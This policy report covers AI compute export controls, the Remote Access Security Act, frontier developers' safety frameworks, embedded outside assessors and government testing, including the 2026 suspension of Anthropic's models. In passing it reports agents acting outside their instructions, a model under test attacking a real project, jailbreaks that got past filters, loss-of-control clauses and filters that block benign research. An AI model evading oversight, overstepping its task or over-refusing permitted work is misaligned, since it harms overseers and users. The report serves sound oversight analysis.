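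Suppose an American supplier is selling servers to a data centre in Japan. The supplier needs a licence before shipping them if it knows that a Beijing company will rent more than the permitted amount of computing power there. If the data centre finds its Beijing customer six months after delivery, the data centre needs the licence instead. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale.

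In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person wilfully avoids the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by refusing to ask who its customers are. But if it asks, receives convincing false papers and sees no warning signs, it probably has no knowledge and needs no licence.

The limit is a total of 12,000,000 TPP across one data centre or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot split one cluster between two neighbouring buildings and count each separately. The firm advises operators to consider whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

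Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat is effective against a business that needs new chips every year or two, but weaker against an operator that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police because a company like ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, both recommends videos and develops large language models, and can use the same kinds of chip for each. To apply the exemption correctly, a data centre operator has to know what its customer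 is running as well as who the customer is.

### What the threshold allows

An H100 has the same processor as the H200, with less memory, so its TPP is also about 15,832. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the figure is 333 chips, or fewer than five of the company's standard 72-chip racks.

The threshold can also be converted into training computation, which laws usually count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Dividing the TPP by the bit length, which is 16 for ordinary training, gives the cluster's top speed:

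12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Chips never reach their top speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If they average 40 per cent of it for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That total is a little under a quarter of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the total to nearly half the threshold.

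The threshold is less cautious than these figures suggest, because it limits the size of the cluster but not how long a customer may use it. At the same 16-bit speed, a customer just below the threshold would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 758 H100s, that would take roughly five months. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power, without a licence under section 744.24, to repeat a training run that was close to the frontier two years ago, but it could not train a model at today's frontier this way in any reasonable time.

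A customer could also split its order among four unconnected providers, each renting out slightly less than the limit, which would together supply about 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Splitting a single training run is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites closely enough might turn them into linked data centres. But a developer can easily run a finished model in four places, or use one site for experiments and another to generate training data.

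A customer who splits an order among several providers might look ordinary to each one because each part is below the limit. In American banking, splitting cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold is itself a crime, and banks must report customers they suspect of it. Export law also forbids deliberate evasion, but no agency totals each customer's chip-hours across all cloud companies. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to track each customer's total chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. That would help with a customer who uses one provider for a long time, but providers would also have to share their totals to catch split orders. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem with customers who buy a dangerous sequence in pieces from several firms.

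### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental itself. The office of one Senate sponsor gives the example of a Chinese company that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in a data centre abroad (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The department could require a licence if it found that this access endangered US national security.

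The House passed its version of the bill on 12 January 2026. Senators from both parties had introduced another version in December 2025, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The bill is not one of the three chip measures described above, and it is unclear whether Senator Tim Scott's endorsement, reported by Political Wire, covers it.

The November rule has made the bill less urgent but does not replace it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and a statute would give the government firmer legal authority. The rule also appears to miss a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States and so need no export licence. Both versions of the bill could cover that company.

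The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers access by any foreign person through a network connection if the Secretary of Commerce decides that it "could pose a serious risk". But the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only people and companies from a few countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the Senate bill, the use must have "demonstrated" a serious risk, and the bill's powers would expire after ten years.

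The main dispute concerns the Senate's definition of a cloud service. The industry distinguishes three kinds:

- **Infrastructure as a service:** the customer rents machines and installs its own software on them.
- **Platform as a service:** the provider manages the machines, and the customer supplies the code and data.
- **Software as a service:** the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot.

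The Senate bill covers only infrastructure. IAPS objects that a company could avoid the bill by training its model on a managed platform instead, and recommends covering those platforms too. This recommendation seems clearly right, since the chips and the resulting model could be identical.

Software is a harder case. The House's wording seems to include it, so the government could control foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS does not rule this out but wants Congress to set careful limits. Leaving software out of the bill would not necessarily protect AI models from restrictions, because the government has already used other export powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

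The Senate bill is also unusual among chip measures in mentioning something like loss of control. Its examples of serious risk include training a model that "evades human control or oversight of automated systems through means of deception or obfuscation". The U.S. House of Representatives passed a version with a similar clause in 2024, but its 2026 version has no such examples. The clause would have a narrow effect even if it became law. It applies to foreign customers from a few countries, and someone would have to know how a model behaves before concluding that it evades oversight. The bill would not cover an American company that trained the same model on the same chips.

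### Who escapes the checks

The gaps are easiest to see by asking what would happen to particular customers.

| Customer | 2024 proposal, never finalised | November 2026 rule, in force |
|---|---|---|
| US company renting any number of chips | Exempt once the provider has established that it and its owners are American | Outside the rule |
| French company renting 2,000 H100s from a US cloud company | Identity check, and a report if it trains a covered model | Outside the rule |
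| Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s in Japan from a Japanese company | Outside the proposal, unless the provider resells a US cloud service | Licence required |
| Chinese company renting 500 H100s in Japan from a US cloud company | Identity check, and a report if it trains a covered model | Below the threshold |
| Chinese company renting 2,000 H100s in Virginia | Identity check, and a report if it trains a covered model | Apparently outside the rule |
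| US company using its own chips | Outside the proposal | Outside the rule |

The exemption for American customers makes sense if the aim is to keep computing power from foreign rivals. It makes less sense for preventing misuse, because Americans can also plan cyberattacks. The checks also do not cover an American developer that loses control of its own model. It is a separate question whether they could help catch an AI system that had escaped and was renting computers for itself.

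Privately owned clusters are perhaps the largest gap, since several of the biggest developers build their own data centres. A developer using its own data centre has no cloud provider to check its identity or count its chip-hours. Its electricity supplier and neighbours will know that the building exists, but not what the developer is training there.

Foreign cloud companies are a smaller gap than they used to be, because the November rule covers chips under American export controls even in foreign-owned data centres. The rule has much less effect on a cloud that runs on Huawei's chips, and a provider with smuggled Nvidia chips is unlikely to apply for a licence.

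Shell companies can defeat both kinds of check. Under the 2024 proposal, five people who each owned 20 per cent of a customer would have fallen below the ownership threshold, and the provider would have had to find out which of them was really in charge. The November rule is based on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and it directs data centres to look for indirect ownership or control. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, a company of that kind could present itself as Singaporean both when it buys chips and when it rents computing power. Customer checks would then add no real protection, because they would depend on the same ownership papers that had already misled the chip seller.

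### The industry's objections

Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on nearly twenty years of official advice that renting out computing power is not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt those systems. Companies would have to check who owns their customers, keep more records and perhaps wait for licences, which could lose them contracts to competitors.

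The cost objection is strongest against the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign account, including free trials. A Brazilian student testing a website would have had to supply much the same information as a company training a large model. The objection is much weaker for customers near the November threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $3.3 million, and a background check would add little to that.

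Lost business is a more serious concern. Chinese customers turned away by American clouds may go to Alibaba or Huawei, and other foreign customers may prefer a provider that does not report to Washington. For the moment, China's shortage of chips limits how many customers its clouds can serve. The U.S. Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress how any new regulations would affect American cloud companies' competitiveness, and to report on ways to protect privacy and reduce compliance costs.

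How much privacy customers lose depends on what the rule requires the provider to find out. A provider can count a customer's chips and hours from its billing records, without opening the customer's files. It needs to know much more to decide whether the customer is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. The Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose raises the same difficulty. A limit based only on the amount of computing power would be less intrusive, but it would restrict many harmless customers.

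## Developers' safety frameworks and their outside assessors

Developers' safety frameworks are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. They cover American developers that train frontier models in their own data centres, whereas chip controls and customer checks do not. Their obvious weakness is that each company writes its own framework and judges its own compliance. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to address this by letting outside assessors work inside the company.

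### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Biosafety level 1 covers microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than an ordinary bench and a sink. Level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola, which staff handle inside sealed cabinets or while wearing sealed suits. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels likewise set stricter rules for guarding and releasing a model the more harm it could do.

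The comparison with biosafety levels is imperfect. Laboratory staff normally know which organism they are handling, and a government manual recommends a level for it. An AI developer has to test its model to learn what the model can do, and it also writes its own rules for which safety level applies.

Biological weapons show how a framework works. A company first describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by giving a small group skills that its members lack. It then sets a threshold, a level of capability that requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which it explained in the September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A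 model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Next the company tests the model. Its staff and contractors ask the model technical questions, give it planning problems and measure how much it helps people who work with it. They often remove the safeguards first, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards, some to stop users from getting dangerous help and others to stop thieves from copying the model. Senior managers then decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

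Companies sometimes apply the safeguards before they are sure a model has reached the threshold for them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### Three frameworks compared

The most detailed frameworks come from three American developers. This section compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

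| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model itself; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misaligned models and automated AI research |
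| Thresholds | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons, with separate thresholds for the other risks | "High" and "Critical" for each risk | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk |
| What happens when a model crosses one | The company explains in a Risk Report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | The company prepares a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards are adequate, before release |
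| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

All three leave the decision with the company. This is the main complaint in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest revision of that company's framework. The commentary welcomes a stricter security standard and a new set of capability levels, but finds the governance section thin and the accountability to outsiders limited.

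The frameworks do more to address loss of control than chip controls or customer checks do. Each has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which could allow models to improve faster than people can supervise them. OpenAI's framework also discusses models that act against the company's wishes during internal use, before any public release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published frameworks in 2025. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the twelve. Elon Musk's xAI was, but its framework set a low standard. The August 2025 version allowed the company to release a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on one honesty test.

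Grades from outside experts show a similar gap. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a panel's grades for eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. No company received more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems far more capable than today's. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but it left the grading to the panel. The grades predate the frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use.

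### Had Mythos 5.2 crossed the line?

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. As Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the underlying model had reached CB-2, and concluded that it had not.

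Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with help from Mythos 5.2. Sixteen worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on rare-earth elements. Afterwards, 13 of the first group and 14 of the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

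Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. If the two measures are comparable, and a working day is eight hours, Mythos 5.2 cut about 120 hours of work to 16. That is a speed-up of 7.5 times, compared with a little over four times for Opus 5.5.

The quality of the work was much less impressive. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. It was very good at searching the literature and computation, but it could not reliably tell a promising idea from a poor one. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace rare experts, and that sort of judgement is much of what makes them valuable. So the results support Anthropic's decision,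 even though the time saved had nearly doubled.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these system cards at length, agrees with the decision but has little confidence in the method. He wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Each model does modestly better than the last, and each time the company decides the improvement isn't enough. At some point a model will improve abruptly, or somebody will find a way around its usual failings, and he doubts these tests would reveal the jump in advance.

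Recent decisions give his worry some weight. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November about Mythos 5.2. A company that has not said what would change its mind can keep reaching the same conclusion for a long time. But a fixed threshold might be arbitrary, since nobody knows whether a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would mean real danger.

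Tests of this kind also take time to organise and involve few people, while Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, notes how heavily Anthropic relied on such labour-intensive exercises. An automated test can run on every new version, but the review identifies no new automated test for CB-2 since May, when Anthropic added one on designing RNA sequences.

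*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels in the wide gap between CB-1 and CB-2. A model would reach one when it removed a particular obstacle to making a weapon, even if others remained. This seems a sensible answer to Mowshowitz's question, because the company would have to say in advance which obstacles it was watching. The paper also notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. The CB-2 decision therefore probably changed little for ordinary users of Fable, but it matters more for Mythos, where the safeguards are looser.

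### How companies prevent misuse

Developers use four main safeguards against people who want a model's help to do harm. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs, often called classifiers, check the conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Staff and software look for suspicious account activity and ban the users responsible. Developers also reserve their least restricted models for vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

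In a test that Anthropic researchers published in January 2025, adding filters to a model cut the success rate of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. An attacker can try many times, however, so even a small failure rate matters.

The filters also stop many harmless requests, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will stop 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A company can make the filter less sensitive, but more malicious requests will then get through.

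Fable's filters pass a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of rejecting it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. It mainly affects people whose legitimate work resembles dangerous work. Patro (2026) gives an example in *Fable is not a useful model*. He maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA data, and asked Fable to plan how to translate it from one programming language to another. The filter immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to the older Opus 4.8, although the task did not involve a pathogen. Researchers who encounter this often enough will move to a competitor's model, which gives every developer a commercial reason to loosen its filters.

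The four safeguards overlap to some degree. A well-disguised request may get past both the model and the filter, since both process the same words. Account monitoring has a better chance of catching someone who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions, though a banned user can open another account. Vetting doesn't depend on how requests are worded, but a front organisation with convincing papers could pass it, much as a shell company can pass the checks on cloud customers.

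All four safeguards operate on the developer's own systems, so someone who stole the model could run it without the filters, bans or vetting, and could probably train away its refusals. The frameworks therefore treat security against theft as a separate safeguard. Misuse safeguards also do little about loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions.

### Rules that the companies can rewrite

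Anthropic has issued seven versions of its framework since the beginning of 2025, according to its own list and the policy's changelog. Google DeepMind has issued three in the same period, and OpenAI has rewritten its framework once. Some revision is reasonable, since nobody had written such policies before 2023 and the models have changed a great deal. The question is whether companies give up commitments when they become burdensome.

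Anthropic's policy change of 24 February 2026 is the most important case. Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next safety level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how version 3.0 dropped this unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

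The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, it leaves the frontier to less careful ones, so the world may be no safer. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as more transparent and accountable. That claim has some merit, because Version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them, and those reviews have since revealed a good deal. But Anthropic could have raised the argument about competitors just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, its models were much closer to the levels at which it might have had to keep that promise.

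A smaller change in May 2025 raises the same suspicion. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by certain employees with access to the systems that hold its models. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to deal with it through its rules for users instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. No authority existed to decide which of the two developers was right.

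The revised OpenAI framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. A contemporary critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new structure more sensible and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI rarely specifies how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

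The clause about rivals is a particular problem for a web of prevention. In Pearson's scheme for biological weapons, one measure is supposed to work when another fails. Under this clause, a careless release by one developer gives another a reason to relax its safeguards. Anthropic's reasoning about pauses has the same effect, so a single company with weak safeguards could lower the standard at several others.

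Laws in California and the European Union have begun to limit this freedom by requiring large developers to have frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match those laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Assessors inside the company

To address the problem of self-assessment, Anthropic has begun to show outsiders much more of the information that bears on the safety of its models, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The outsiders publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot publish all the information itself, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR has the deepest access, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. The announcement followed several incidents since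 August in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions.

*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, space in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

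OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has an agreed scope, whereas METR's brief at Anthropic covers the company's models, safety practices and risk management. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, which could matter if a report concerns a model about to be released. An advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot.

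Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

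Anthropic's independence requirements exclude assessors who own shares in the company, but friendships are harder to regulate because the field is small and the people who understand frontier models best have often worked with one another. The assessors' lack of authority is a more serious problem. A bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to see the books. The regulator can also punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can ignore any criticism that METR publishes.

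METR's reports of 5 November show what an assessor of this kind can achieve. They concern automated AI research, the capability most closely connected with loss of control. In its public Risk Report of August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

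The public sentence was more confident than the evidence behind it, though not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without METR's access. A few days later, Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which Mowshowitz disputes.

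The reasons for METR's conclusions are much harder to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It warned that other experts might have interpreted much of the redacted evidence differently.

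Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She wrote that the missing material could speed up other developers, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a parliamentary committee can read a commercial secret without publishing it, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

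## Government testing of models and the power to stop a release

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release. Like the private assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI, they depend on the developers' cooperation. They can also draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a government would not share with a non-profit. Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart can stop a release, though the US government used export law to stop one in June 2026.

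### How an institute tests a model

Testing starts with an agreement, because neither British law nor US federal law obliges a developer to hand over a model. The developer usually gives the institute access over the internet some weeks before release and keeps the trained parameters on its own servers. It may supply one version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do, and another with safeguards for testers to try to get past.

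The testers give the model questions that software can grade and tasks in simulated computer networks, and they bring in specialists in biology or hacking. They also give it tools and repeated attempts, because a model that fails at first may succeed when it can use a search engine and try again. The developer gets the results first and may fix weaknesses before release. Some results later become public, but others, particularly those on weapons, stay secret.

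Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and the company's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests.

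A clean result like this is weaker evidence than it seems. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and every one fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At that upper limit, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still succeed about ten times. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. Testing can itself do damage. In July 2026, a model that the British institute was testing attacked a real software project.

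Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an institute needs no permission to test one. In September 2025 the American institute reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. But DeepSeek had already released the model, so the finding could do little more than warn users.

### The British and American institutes

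Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute began at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both governments dropped "safety" from the name, but the American institute's role changed more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation and told CAISI to serve as the industry's main contact in government and to examine foreign models. The British institute kept its research on loss of control.

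| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Mandate | Serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Voluntary standards; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models |
| Budget | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress for the 2024 fiscal year |
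| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | A much smaller team |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement, first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 |
| Publication | Regular research reports and some results on named models | Selected evaluations, several of them of Chinese models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The budget figures come from different years, but the gap is large enough to matter. The United States has most of the frontier developers but the smaller testing body. Britain does a good deal of the public testing of American models, which it can do only as long as American companies and the American government allow it.

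### The international network

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. More countries are building their own institutes. LawAI, an American research organisation, notes that Germany has established one.

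Members have run joint tests since the network began. In the first, several institutes gave the same questions to one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in test setup could change the score. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. This work is useful because institutes can learn little from each other's results unless they measure the same way. But the tests fall well short of joint inspections, since members generally test models that are already available and no member has to act on what another finds. Among members, only the European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers.

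American support weakened soon after the founding meeting. The Trump administration left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States stayed in the network when its name changed, and the new name suited the American preference for measurement over safety. In 2026 the United States made the most consequential decisions about frontier models on its own.

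### An order without a licence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began work on an executive order. A draft in May would have let the government have a new model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted a limit of 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, which set the limit at 30 days.

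The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests, how capable at cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
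4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the head start to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait considerably longer. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

CAISI has no named role in any of this. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expects the government's assessments may build on CAISI's evaluations, but an intelligence agency decides which models count. The definition depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a pathogen or for resisting its developer's control.

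The order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That is the administration's official position. The White House had also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, and called such oversight overreach that would chill free speech and innovation. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a measure for cybersecurity and American leadership. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the president could not have created a licensing system this way, since the order invokes no statute that would allow one, and expected the courts to frustrate any attempt.

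### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department blocked two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and the less restricted Mythos 5 was for a small group of organisations doing defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model anywhere in the world. The company could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after they went on the market.

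The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

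Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), relying on press accounts, describes concerns about access to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic disputes that the finding was this serious. Its staff gave the same problems to weaker models, and several found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

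Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and nobody has published the Amazon report for others to check. But the claim is specific enough that the government could have refuted it, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted its order, and the department either acted before consulting them or gave more weight to something it has not disclosed.

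On 26 June, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported. Bove puts the number of organisations at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed blocked until 30 June and returned on 1 July. The government restored Mythos 5 first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if it cared most about who the users were.

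Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts more harmless programming. It promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in any area relevant to national security, a wider category than the order covers. It also promised staff and computing power for official tests.

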